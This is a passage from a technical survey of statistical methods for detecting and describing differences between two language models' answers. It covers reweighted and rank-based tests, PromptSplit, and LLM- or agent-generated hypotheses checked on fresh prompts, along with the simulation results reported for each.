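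With 500 records in each log, one of the settings that Lee and colleagues tabulate keeps 900 of the 1,000. The number of records to draw from A's log then averages 450, with a standard deviation of 15, so either log needs more than 500 records less than once in a thousand runs. The number of discarded records grows roughly with the square root of n, so long logs lose only a small fraction of their records. If the original test has the right level and its power approaches 1 as the data grow, the converted test has the same properties.

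This precaution matters for some tests but not others. In one simulation with 2,000 records, a fast approximation of KCI called RCIT raised false alarms in 50% of runs without the conversion and in 4.8% with it. In two other simulations, RCIT worked well with or without the conversion. The generalised covariance measure worked well without it in all three. Replacing about √n of the n records barely changes this measure's statistic, because each record contributes a product of two prediction errors that averages zero under the null hypothesis.

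In one case, the conversion also raised the false alarm rate. The method compares how well the outcome can be predicted with and without an extra variable. When it used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, its false alarm rates were about 25% to 28% with the conversion and 4% to 7% without it. Analysts who use the conversion should therefore check it on data with no difference, for example by splitting one model's log into two groups according to a feature of the prompts.

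### Reweighting one log to match the other

The other route makes B's log resemble A's. Let r(x) = π_A(x)/π_B(x) be the ratio of the two prompt distributions. The models have no conditional difference exactly when

π_A(x) P_A(y|x) = r(x) π_B(x) P_B(y|x)

for every prompt and answer. The analyst can therefore give each of B's records the weight r(x) and compare the result with A's log by an ordinary test for two distributions.

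In the example of two identical models, A's log is 90% medical and B's is 10% medical. A medical record from B gets the weight 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a legal one gets 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. B's reweighted refusal rate is

0.1 × 9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.1 = 0.82

which is A's rate. Without weights it was 0.18, so the false difference of 64 points has disappeared.

This correction loses information. If B's log has 1,000 records, 90% of the total weight falls on the 100 medical ones. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the usual measure of the loss. Here it is 123 records, or about 12% of the log. The loss can be far greater with more varied prompts. If the two logs' averages differ by one standard deviation in each of four independent, normally distributed prompt features, the effective sample size is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the log. With ten such features, it is 0.005%.

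Since r is unknown, the analyst estimates it by training a classifier to predict from the prompt alone which log a record came from. With logs of equal length, a medical prompt comes from A with probability 0.9, so its weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Errors in the estimated weights create false differences between the models. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are too close to 0.5, and the estimated weights are 6 and 4/9. B's reweighted refusal rate is then 58% instead of 82%, a gap of 24 points. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce this gap, and with enough of them it will be statistically significant in any test.

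#### A classifier or an MMD on the weighted records

After estimating the weights, the analyst can train a second classifier to predict the model from the prompt and answer together, weighting B's records in both training and evaluation. Let c_A be the share of A's held-out records that the classifier assigns to A, and c_B the weighted share of B's held-out records that it assigns to B. If the models do not differ, c_A + c_B = 1 on average for every classifier. For example, a classifier that assigns every medical record to A and every legal record to B has c_A = 0.9. It also classifies 90% of B's records correctly, but those are the legal records, which have weight 1/9, so c_B = 0.1.

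With m held-out records from each model, the test statistic is

√m (c_A + c_B − 1) / √(s_A² + s_B²)

where s_A² and s_B² are the sample variances of the individual scores. The analyst reports a difference at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 1.645. For the best possible classifier, c_A + c_B − 1 equals the total variation between A's log and the reweighted log of B. This is Σ_x π_A(x) TV(x), the average conditional difference on A's prompts.

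The MMD can use the same weights. For two records a and a′ from A and two records b and b′ from B, each a pair of prompt and answer, it becomes

E[k(a, a′)] + E[r(b) r(b′) k(b, b′)] − 2E[r(b) k(a, b)]

Shuffling labels no longer gives the right threshold, because the prompts in the two logs differ. Lee and colleagues instead multiply the records' contributions to the statistic by random numbers with mean zero and recompute it many times. They also offer a version that divides the records into blocks and treats the block averages as independent, so the threshold comes from a normal distribution. This version compares fewer pairs and usually has less power.

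#### Dividing the data

The analyst should estimate r on different records from those used in the test, and it is difficult to choose how to divide them. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, at a sample size of 2,000, the MMD with all pairs had a false alarm rate of 65% when 20% of the records were used to estimate r and 6.2% when 80% were. But using more records to estimate r leaves fewer for the test, which reduces its power. At a sample size of 200, the test with the 80% share detected a real difference in only 24% of runs, and its false alarm rate was 9.2%.

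The MMD test requires the squared error of the estimated ratio to shrink faster than 1/√n. Lee and colleagues note that this is possible if the ratio has more than d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of prompt features. For an embedding of 384 numbers, that means more than 192 derivatives, which nobody could check. This is the worst case. The error shrinks much faster if the prompts vary mainly along a few directions, or if a simple formula for the ratio is correct. The classifier test requires even greater accuracy.

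### Weighted ranks

*A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) uses the same ratio in a rank test. Like the test by Zhu and colleagues, it checks whether ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without repeated prompts, the test has to rank one record from B among m records from A with different prompts, and it uses weights to correct for the difference in prompts.

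Each record has a score, V(x, y) = P_A(y|x)/P_B(y|x), which is how many times as likely the answer is under A as under B. Record i has a weight p_i proportional to π_B(x_i)/π_A(x_i), and the weights in each batch sum to 1. The rank U of B's record is the total weight of the records with lower scores, plus a random fraction of the total weight of the records with the same score, including B's record itself. Suppose the batch holds three medical records and one legal record from the hospital, and B's record is legal. The weights of a medical record and a legal record are in the ratio 1/9 to 9, so each medical record has 0.6% of the total weight and each of the two legal records has 49%. The rank therefore depends almost entirely on how the scores of the two legal records compare.

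If the models do not differ, U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they do, B's answers tend to have low scores and U averages below ½. Hu and Lei repeat the comparison with K separate batches and compute

T = √(12K) (½ − average of U)

where the 12 comes from the variance of a uniform variable, which is 1/12. They report a difference at the 0.05 level if T exceeds 1.645.

An analyst has to estimate both V and the weights. With correct weights, the false alarm rate is right for any score, so a poor estimate of V only reduces power, but poor weights invalidate the test. Hu and Lei tried several estimators on data in which the two conditional distributions were equal. False alarm rates stayed close to 5% with the true weights and ranged from 4.4% to 6.5% with logistic regression, which had the correct form in this simulation.

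With random forests and batches of five, the false alarm rate was 10% when B had 200 records and 78% when it had 5,000, although the weights had become more accurate. When B had 5,000 records and the batch size was 50, every run gave a false alarm. As with KCI's regressions, the threshold shrinks faster than the estimation error. When Hu and Lei kept the random forest for the score but used the true weights, the rates returned to between 3.5% and 6%.

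In Hu and Lei's real-data example, the result depended heavily on the choice of classifier. They divided NASA measurements of wing noise into two groups by air speed, left air speed out of the recorded variables, and tested whether noise depended on the other variables in the same way in both groups. The median p-value was at most 0.003 with logistic regression and at least 0.29 with a neural network. They trust the neural network more because it better predicted which group a measurement belonged to. This is a sensible check, but no independent evidence shows which result is correct. An accuracy of about 90% also means that the two groups overlap little, so the weights must be extreme.

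In *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics with Application to Conditional Distribution Testing* (2025), Chen and Lei add a correction term that makes the test less sensitive to estimation errors. Such corrections are generally designed so that small errors affect the result only through their products or squares, which means an error of 10% has an effect on the order of 1%. The correction does not help when the estimates are far off.

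### Smoothing over nearby prompts

Yan and Zhang's method does not need the ratio. For each prompt x, it estimates each model's distribution of answers from the records in that model's log whose prompts are close to x, giving closer prompts more weight. It compares the two estimates using an energy distance or an MMD, then combines the results over prompts. With the MMD, the method resembles a smoothed ECMMD for separately collected logs. The test's threshold comes from a local bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new answers for each prompt from those given to nearby prompts.

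The method replaces the assumption about the ratio with one about smoothness. Each log needs enough records near x, and answers must not change much within that neighbourhood. Meeting both conditions is already difficult with four prompt features.

### Level and power in simulations

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on numerical data with ten prompt features. In the case shown below, B's answers were shifted by 0.5 relative to A's, with heavy-tailed noise. The logs' averages differed by one standard deviation in four features, which gives the effective sample of 1.8%. An easier version restricted all features to between −0.5 and 0.5, which bounds the weights and raises the effective sample to about 73%. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which each test reported a difference at a sample size of 2,000.

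| Method | False alarms, unbounded weights | Power, unbounded weights | False alarms, bounded weights | Power, bounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted classifier | 2.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 99.0% |
| Weighted MMD, all pairs | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Weighted ranks | 3.0% | 68.8% | 6.2% | 99.6% |
| Weighted ranks, debiased | 6.0% | 67.4% | 4.4% | 99.4% |
| RCIT, converted | 4.8% | 61.0% | 4.0% | 96.2% |
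| Generalised covariance measure, converted | 4.4% | 70.2% | 6.0% | 93.0% |
| Smoothed MMD | 5.6% | 49.0% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Smoothed energy distance | 5.8% | 52.0% | 6.0% | 98.8% |

Nearly every method works when the logs overlap well. With unbounded weights, the weighted classifier and the weighted MMD rarely detect the difference between the models, even though that difference is the same. The tests also controlled false alarms less reliably in smaller samples. At a sample size of 200, RCIT had false alarm rates of 14% to 17%, and the weighted classifier reached 22% with bounded weights.

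The ranking of the tests changes with the kind of difference. In another simulation, the two models' answers differed mainly in spread. With bounded weights and 2,000 records, the weighted MMD detected this difference in every run. With the records divided in the same way, the weighted rank test detected it in 5.8% of runs, barely above its significance level. The rank test needs a good estimate of V, and the linear logistic regression that Lee and colleagues used cannot represent a difference in spread. The generalised covariance measure, which is built to detect shifts in averages, also had almost no power in this simulation.

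Lee and colleagues also drew samples from a data set of superconducting materials with 81 features and made the two conditional distributions equal. When they estimated the weights with linear logistic regression, several of the tests falsely reported a difference more often than their 5% level allows, the weighted classifier most clearly. A more flexible kernel version of the regression reduced the problem considerably. Prompt embeddings usually have several times as many features as this data set.

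### False rejections with real text

The most direct evidence on language data comes from *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether the content of a model's answer helps predict its rating, once the answer's length and other recorded characteristics are known. If the rating has only two values, this compares two conditional distributions. To test whether two models differ, we can replace the rating with the model identity and the recorded characteristics with features of the prompt.

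Their test, CLEAR, first predicts the outcome from the recorded characteristics. For two models, this means estimating the probability that a prompt came from A's log. Let e_i be the prediction error for record i, with A coded as 1 and B as 0. CLEAR then links each answer to the answers most similar to it and computes, up to its sign,

T = Σ e_i e_j / √(Σ e_i² e_j²)

where both sums run over linked pairs. If similar answers come from the same model more often than their prompts would predict, the products tend to be positive. The test reports a difference at the 0.05 level when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

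In the example of two identical models with unequal logs, a refused medical prompt has an error of 0.1 if it comes from A and −0.9 if it comes from B. Nine in ten refused medical prompts come from A, so their errors average zero. If the analyst ignored the prompts and predicted 0.5 for every record, the errors of refused records would average 0.32, and the test would wrongly indicate that the models differ.

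Liu and colleagues checked false alarm rates by taking real texts and characteristics from two public collections, OpenAssistant and Chatbot Arena, and simulating outcomes that depended only on the characteristics. Some existing methods falsely detected an effect of content in up to 81% of runs at the 5% level. CLEAR's rates were between 4.8% and 6.0%, and went up to 7.8% in simulations with numerical data, images and networks.

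The methods with inflated false alarm rates included the comparison of predictions with and without an extra variable, which also failed for Lee and colleagues after conversion. CLEAR avoids part of the difficulty because it doesn't predict anything from an embedding of the answer. It still needs a good prediction from the recorded characteristics, which in this experiment were a few numbers such as word counts. An analyst comparing two models would have to predict the log from the whole prompt, which is much harder, so the low false alarm rates may not carry over.

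CLEAR can also miss differences that cancel out across prompts. The opposite models from earlier receive the same prompts but refuse different topics. Each model produces half of all refusals, so a refusal is no more likely to resemble other answers from its own model than answers from the other. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can lose power when the direction of an effect changes with the adjustment variables. They suggest linking records that have both similar adjustment variables and similar outcomes, which here would be prompts and answers.

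Another problem is that most of these methods divide the data at random, and the result can depend on the division. For 3,400 human ratings of answers in OpenAssistant, CLEAR gave a p-value below 0.05 in 196 of 200 random divisions, while a competing test called PCM did so in 111. An analyst who ran PCM once would have had nearly even odds of either conclusion. Both Liu and colleagues and Hu and Lei repeat the division many times and report twice the median p-value, which controls the false alarm rate if each p-value is valid.

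### Prompts that occur in only one log

All these methods require prompts that could have occurred in both logs. If only A's users ask about a topic, weighting can't make up for B's missing answers, and smoothing would use B's answers to questions on other subjects. The analyst can detect this problem with the classifier that estimates the ratio. If it gives a prompt a 99.9% chance of coming from A, B's log has almost no comparable records.

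One remedy is to restrict the comparison to prompts for which the classifier's probability is between, say, 10% and 90%. With logs of equal length, this keeps every weight between 1/9 and 9. Dropping records based on their prompts does not create a conditional difference, as long as the same rule applies to both logs and the analyst sets it using other data. The conclusion then covers only the remaining prompts, and the analyst should report how many there are. In their simulations, Hu and Lei similarly removed data points with density ratios outside 1/100 to 100.

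Describing the prompts more coarsely also improves the overlap, but it changes the hypothesis being tested. Two logs may both contain many medical questions, with A's users asking mostly about doses and B's mostly about symptoms. A test that conditions only on the topic pools these different questions, so it can reject the null hypothesis even when A and B are the same model.

### Context the log does not record

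The input to a language model is everything in its context: the system prompt, earlier messages, retrieved documents and any stored notes about the user. Many logs keep only the last message. Let h stand for the missing context. If the two models are identical, their answers to the recorded prompt x still follow

P(y | x, A's log) = Σ_h P(h | x, A's log) P(y | x, h)

and the same formula with B's log for B. The distributions of h can differ even when x is word for word the same.

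Suppose the recorded message is "How much is safe?" and both models refuse it 90% of the time after a conversation about overdoses and 10% of the time otherwise. If the message follows such a conversation in half of A's records and a tenth of B's, A's logged refusal rate is 50% and B's is 18%. A within-prompt shuffle, a weighted test and a smoothed test would all correctly find that the logged answers differ given the recorded prompt. The analyst would be wrong to attribute this difference to the models, and more records would make that mistake more likely. Missing context can also hide a real difference between the models, as pooling over prompts can.

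As with pooling, the gap between identical models on a recorded prompt cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of h given that prompt. In the example, the distance is 0.4 and the gap is 0.32. For context alone to produce a gap of 0.8, the distance would have to be at least 0.8, so an analyst who knows something about the users can judge whether context plausibly explains the gap.

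Recording the full conversation removes this problem but reduces the overlap. From the second message on, the history contains the model's earlier answers, and users react to them. If A gives long answers and B gives short ones, B's users may ask for more detail far more often. Conversations that contain A's text hardly ever occur in B's log, so a classifier can easily tell the two logs apart. An analyst can avoid this by using only the first message of each conversation, but will miss differences that appear later.

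Logs can also leave out answers. If a provider deletes blocked answers, or keeps only conversations that users rated, the chance that a record stays in the log depends on the answer. Weights based on prompts cannot correct for this, because two identical models will have different logged answers to the same prompt if the deletion rules differ.

If both models are still available, the analyst can send prompts from the logs, with their full context, to both models. The logs then serve only as a source of realistic prompts, and the tests for shared prompts apply without estimating a ratio. If a provider has withdrawn a model, the old log may be the only record of its outputs.

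## Finding the prompts on which the models differ

A small p-value shows that two models differ on some prompts, but not which ones. The tester could run a separate test on every prompt, but this would take many answers. In the earlier example with the answer "seven", the test needed twelve answers from each model to detect a large difference on one prompt in 91% of repetitions, so testing 1,000 prompts would take 24,000 answers. The result would also be only a list of prompts, and a developer usually wants a description of them, such as "questions about drug doses". To get one, the tester can sort the prompts into groups that share a difference, or have a language model propose a description and then check it.

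### PromptSplit

PromptSplit, which Lotfian and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, finds such groups from a single answer per prompt. It starts from the same product-kernel features as the kernel tests, written here for a record z = (x, y):

f(z) = φ(x) ⊗ ψ(y)

An MMD test averages these vectors over each model's records. PromptSplit instead averages the product of each vector with itself, which gives one matrix per model, and subtracts one matrix from the other:

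C_A = (1/n) Σ_i f(a_i) f(a_i)ᵀ

Λ = C_A − η C_B

Here a_1 to a_n are A's records, and C_B is the same average over B's m records. The weight η is usually 1. With a larger η, only record types that A produces much more often than B give positive eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of Λ is a direction v for which Λv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If v has length 1, then λ = vᵀΛv, which for η = 1 is the average squared projection of A's records onto v minus the same average for B's. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which A's average exceeds B's the most. The records that project most strongly onto it form a group of similar prompts with similar answers, and A produces this combination more often than B. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues correspond to combinations that B produces more often.

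In the refusal example, let the prompt kernel be 1 when two prompts have the same topic and the answer kernel be 1 when two answers are of the same kind, and let both be 0 otherwise. There are four possible feature vectors, one for each combination of topic and answer. Both matrices are diagonal and contain the share of records with each combination, so the eigenvalues are the differences between the two models' shares. The table gives these differences for the two models that refuse opposite topics, and for two identical models with unequal logs.

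| Combination | Opposite models: A, B | Eigenvalue | Identical models: A, B | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, refused | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.81, 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Medical, answered | 0.05, 0.45 | −0.40 | 0.09, 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Legal, refused | 0.05, 0.45 | −0.40 | 0.01, 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Legal, answered | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.09, 0.81 | −0.72 |

For the opposite models, PromptSplit correctly picks out refused medical prompts and answered legal prompts as typical of A. For the identical models, it wrongly picks out refused medical prompts too, with an even larger eigenvalue. The method therefore needs matching prompt distributions.

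In the first case, the eigenvalue 0.40 occurs twice. Any mixture of its two eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the computer may combine refused medical prompts and answered legal ones in one group. The groups are well defined only when their eigenvalues are clearly different.

#### The block kernel matrix

Λ is too large to compute directly. If the prompt and the answer each have 512 features, the joint vector has 262,144 entries and Λ has about 69 billion. PromptSplit avoids this with a matrix that has one row and one column per record. Let S_AB hold the products k(x, x′) k̃(y, y′) for every record of A paired with every record of B, and define S_AA, S_BA and S_BB in the same way. The matrix K has four blocks:

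- top left: S_AA/n
- top right: S_AB/√(nm)
- bottom left: −η S_BA/√(nm)
- bottom right: −η S_BB/m

K has the same non-zero eigenvalues as Λ. If F is the matrix whose rows are all the feature vectors, then Λ = FᵀDF, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/n for each of A's records and −η/m for each of B's. Moving Fᵀ from the front of this product to the end does not change the non-zero eigenvalues, so DFFᵀ has the same ones, and the entries of FFᵀ are kernel values. Rescaling the rows and columns of DFFᵀ then gives K without changing the eigenvalues.

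Each entry of an eigenvector of K belongs to one record, so the groups are easy to identify. For the opposite models, with equal numbers of records, one eigenvector has the same positive entry for every medical prompt that A refused, the negative of that entry for every medical prompt that B refused, and zero everywhere else. With real text the entries vary gradually, and the tester reads the records with the largest entries.

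#### The eigenvalues add up to an MMD

With η = 1, the sum of the squared eigenvalues is the squared size of C_A − C_B, that is, the sum of its squared entries. The inner product of two matrices f fᵀ and f′f′ᵀ is (f · f′)², and f · f′ is the product kernel κ(z, z′) = k(x, x′) k̃(y, y′). Expanding the square therefore gives

Σ_i λ_i² = E[κ²(a, a′)] + E[κ²(b, b′)] − 2E[κ²(a, b)]

The right side is the squared MMD with the kernel κ² in place of κ. For the opposite models it is 4 × 0.40² = 0.64, the same as the statistic D from the kernel tests when topics have zero similarity. PromptSplit thus splits this squared MMD into parts and attaches records to each part. Squaring makes the kernel stricter, since it lowers a similarity of 0.9 to 0.81 and narrows a Gaussian kernel by a factor of √2.

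In a sample, the averages in this formula include each record paired with itself. If κ(z, z) = 1, those pairs alone contribute 1/n + 1/m, so two samples from the same model also produce positive and negative eigenvalues. PromptSplit has no p-value and no threshold for deciding which eigenvalues are noise. If both models answered the same prompts, the tester can get a p-value by randomly swapping the two models' answers within prompts and recomputing the largest eigenvalue each time.

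#### Running time and approximation error

The time to find the eigenvectors of K grows with the cube of the number of records. For large samples, Lotfian and colleagues replace each record's joint features with r random features and compute the eigenvectors of an r × r matrix instead. For Gaussian kernels, these random features are cosines and sines of random combinations of the prompt and answer features. The table gives Lotfian and colleagues' running times in seconds.

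| Sample size | Exact method | r = 1,000 | r = 2,000 | r = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 43.7 | 88.2 |
| 5,000 | 111.9 | 5.4 | 40.3 | 162.8 |
| 10,000 | 902.8 | 7.8 | 64.2 | 158.5 |
| 30,000 | – | 17.8 | 72.3 | 207.0 |

Recomputing the eigenvalues for 199 random swaps would give the missing p-value and take about an hour at r = 1,000 and a sample size of 30,000.

The accuracy of the approximation is less clear. In the preprint's abstract, Lotfian and colleagues put the error at order 1/r², but their Theorem 1 gives order 1/√r. Doubling r would reduce the error by 75% at the first rate but only 29% at the second. The abstract of the ICML version mentions only "a controlled approximation", without a rate. Theorem 1 is also weak in practice. With r = 3,000, it guarantees with 95% probability that the distance between the exact and approximate lists of eigenvalues is below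 0.25. That bound is much larger than the eigenvalues in an experiment with two image generators and prompts about occupations, which ranged from 0.016 to 0.065 for the four groups shown. The proof also needs repair, because it applies an inequality for symmetric matrices to K, which is not symmetric because its off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs. Finally, the theorem does not bound the error in the eigenvectors, which testers use to identify the groups.

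In experiments on 30,000 image captions, the leading groups were almost identical at r = 3,000 and r = 5,000. Using r = 800 still recovered the main groups but made the smaller ones noisier.

#### Planted and real differences

Lotfian and colleagues tested the method on pictures of digits with 20 prompts, one for each digit in colour and one for each digit in greyscale, and 1,000 images per prompt. They changed the images for ten of the prompts. One data set had greyscale images for the prompts for coloured digits 5 to 9, and the other had coloured images for the prompts for greyscale digits 0 to 4. The ten leading groups corresponded exactly to these ten prompts. The case was easy because the change affected every image for half of the prompts.

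PromptSplit also deliberately created differences in text by giving one model, DeepSeek-R1, different constraints on its answers in two runs. The constraints changed the answers to questions about film genres and historical events but were meant to leave the answers to a third set of prompts unchanged. The method returned two large eigenvalues, one for each altered set.

Lotfian and colleagues compared Qwen 3's and Gemma 3's answers to 20,000 questions from NQ-Open, a dataset of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. One leading group consisted of questions about actors. Qwen answered "Morgan Freeman" when asked who played Kelly and Jessie in *Saved by the Bell*, who voiced Gaston in *Beauty and the Beast* and who plays Nell Jones in *NCIS: Los Angeles*. Gemma gave four different names, all also wrong. Another group contained questions about US presidents, to which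 Qwen often answered "Franklin D. Roosevelt".

Qwen's habit produced a large eigenvalue because it gave the same answer to many similar questions. Gemma's scattered wrong answers are harder for the method to find, since each different name adds its own small eigenvalue. A tester who looks only at the largest eigenvalues will mostly see the repetitive habits of each model. Rare differences also rank low. If two models differ on only 1% of prompts, no eigenvalue can exceed 0.01.

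The groups also depend on the embeddings, since PromptSplit cannot separate answers that have nearly the same vector. A person still has to read the records in each group and decide what they have in common.

### Proposing a difference in words

A language model can do that reading. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for comparing a model with an altered version of itself. The pipeline first divides a bank of prompts into groups of related prompts, called contexts. If the bank has no natural groups, it clusters the prompts by their embeddings. Both models then answer every prompt with the same decoding settings.

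Within each context, the pipeline sets aside some prompts for validation. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to the remaining prompts and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then receives the hypothesis, a held-out prompt and one answer to it, without being told which model wrote the answer. It scores, from 0 to 100, how well the answer matches the description of one model or the other. If the hypothesis is useful, the two models' answers get different scores. Pope and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other. A useless hypothesis has an AUC of 0.5. A rank test turns the scores into a p-value, and a correction for testing many hypotheses limits to 5% the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false.

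To test whether the pipeline recovers known differences, Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They used 35 contexts unrelated to the persona and repeated the experiment four times per persona. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed validation, with a mean AUC of 0.94. In every run, at least one validated hypothesis described the planted persona.

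But only 65% of contexts produced a hypothesis that matched the persona. Almost all the other hypotheses also passed validation, with an average AUC of 0.90, and they typically described a related but vaguer trait. A hypothesis can therefore help tell the models apart, and pass validation, even if it is partly wrong. Pope and colleagues make the same point and add that a hypothesis often combines several differences and that the test does not check each clause. Their pipeline also produces a more readable summary of recurring themes, but it does not test those themes.

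They then applied the pipeline to three altered models. The first was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The second was Llama 3 8B, in which they had edited ten facts by changing the weights directly. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The prompts were statements about personality and values (Persona), the openings of encyclopedia-style texts (BOLD) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

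| Altered model | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often drifted to politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so that edit had probably affected responses to unrelated prompts. A conventional benchmark that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had shown almost no change in this model.

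The pipeline also gives some information about where the models differ. It computes a second AUC for each hypothesis on prompts from other contexts. For the edited model on BOLD, the average AUC fell from 0.709 in the context that produced the hypothesis to 0.608 elsewhere, so part of the difference was specific to certain kinds of prompts. The model trained to forget Harry Potter differed detectably on BOLD, where it often left sentences incomplete, but hardly at all on the other two collections.

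None of the 135 hypotheses passed on Persona, which Pope and colleagues cite as evidence that their pipeline does not report false differences. The result is encouraging because so many hypotheses were tested. But it is less direct evidence than comparing a model with itself would be, because the two models did differ and nobody knows how many of the hypotheses were false.

### Language models against sparse autoencoders

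*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of producing such hypotheses. Both start from two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. The method clusters these differences by their embeddings, and a language model summarises each cluster as a hypothesis of the form "Model A does X more".

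The second method runs all the answers through a separate "reader" model. A sparse autoencoder, which is another network, breaks the reader's internal activity into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Many features are recognisable, such as table syntax or an apologetic tone. The method selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two models' answers, and a language model turns them into hypotheses.

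Kempf and colleagues evaluated the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, a judge model decided whether the behaviour applied more to A's answer, more to B's, or to neither. The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared. Its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the behaviour applied more to the predicted model's answer. Earlier work had combined the two into one number, the difference between how often the judge chose each model. That number is 0.10 both for a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, and for one that appears on every prompt but is stronger in the predicted model on only 55% of them.

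Their first test case was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. The corresponding hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the trained model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

The methods also found undocumented differences between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The language-model method found that the newer preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", and the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in Markdown. A direct count found tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's, confirming both descriptions. Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, and the language-model method gave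 more general descriptions.

Neither method detected that a version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume its user is a woman. Both picked up shorter and less detailed answers instead, which were a real side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that none of the model's answers to the WildChat prompts stated the assumption explicitly. Few of those prompts gave the model a reason to mention the user's gender.

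Hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more" can miss differences that go in opposite directions on different prompts, as pooling can. With the two models that refuse opposite topics, A and B each account for half of the refusals that the other model did not share. A cluster of these refusals would have no majority, and "A refuses more" would be 50% accurate. The method finds this difference only if the descriptions mention the topic, so that refused medical questions and refused legal questions end up in separate clusters. Pope and colleagues' contexts reduce the problem, because a hypothesis about medical prompts is compared only with other evidence from medical prompts.

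### Agents that write their own prompts

With a fixed set of prompts, these methods can find only the differences that appear on those prompts. One way to find others is to change the prompts during the search. For image generators, *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* describes CompCon, an evolutionary search for visual attributes that one model produces more often than the other, and for the kinds of prompts that trigger them. For example, one model might add flames to pictures whenever the prompt expresses a strong emotion.

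Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team compared chatbots using an agent, which is a language model that can act repeatedly and look at the results. The agent starts from one of 50 seed prompts. In each of up to ten rounds, it writes new prompts and receives up to five answers from each model. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical, to beware of small samples, and to state both what the difference is and when it occurs. At the end, the agent reports either a difference or that it found none.

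The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro use different algorithms when asked for a fast way to compute Fibonacci numbers. It also found that Gemini 3 Flash often named the hero "Elias Thorne" in short stories about a "brave" member of some profession, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names. Few fixed collections contain enough prompts of this kind to show such differences. Both examples come from the three findings that a language model picked as the most interesting of nearly 50 for each pair of models. Findings held up in the team's spot checks, but the team did not report a systematic validation.

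To check for false positives, the team ran the agent on pairs of identical models. The team describes the rate of reported differences as low and expects that more work could reduce it.

The team also planted differences that depend on the prompt. One model received a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French, only when the prompt met a trigger condition, such as having fewer than 30 words. The team used seven triggers and three behaviours. Each report earned up to half a point each for identifying the trigger and the behaviour. In one successful run, the agent reported that the model switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters.

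The agent was generally better at identifying how the models differed than at finding the prompts that triggered the difference. When the trigger was a spelling error, which none of the seed prompts contained, one report instead described how the two models answered the question "Are you Gemini?". That question has no spelling error, so the models should have behaved identically. The finding was either a false alarm or an effect of the experimental set-up, which included an instruction never to reveal the hidden prompt.

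The team planted subtler changes, such as answers that were 10% longer or Python code with different indentation, and compared the agent with a nearly identical one that had access only to the altered model. The agent that saw both models did better on almost every combination of trigger and behaviour. Two-space indentation, for example, looks normal unless it can be compared with the other model's four spaces.

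But the agent also failed to find the assumption about the user's gender in the altered Gemma model, although it could have asked the model what to wear to a wedding. Like Kempf and colleagues' methods, it reported shorter answers with less formatting. Google DeepMind's team attributes the failure to the altered model's training, which had caused many other changes that were easier to notice. Ordinary fine-tuning also has side effects, so an auditor would have to deal with the same problem. Giving the agent a list of the differences already found and asking for others might help.

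### Confirming a hypothesis on fresh prompts

Every method in this section searches many possible differences and reports the most striking ones, some of which will look striking by chance. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts to two identical models, A and B, each of which refuses every prompt with probability 0.5, and divides the prompts into 50 groups of 20. In any one group, the gap between the refusal rates has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. In the group where A's refusal rate exceeds B's the most, the gap will average about 35 points. If the tester sends new prompts from that group to both models, the expected gap is zero.

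A standard p-value computed from the data used to select the group would therefore be misleading. A test on fresh data is valid whether the hypothesis came from an eigenvector, a language model or a guess, because those data were not used in the search. Before collecting the new answers, the tester has to write down the hypothesis, including which model shows the behaviour and on which prompts.

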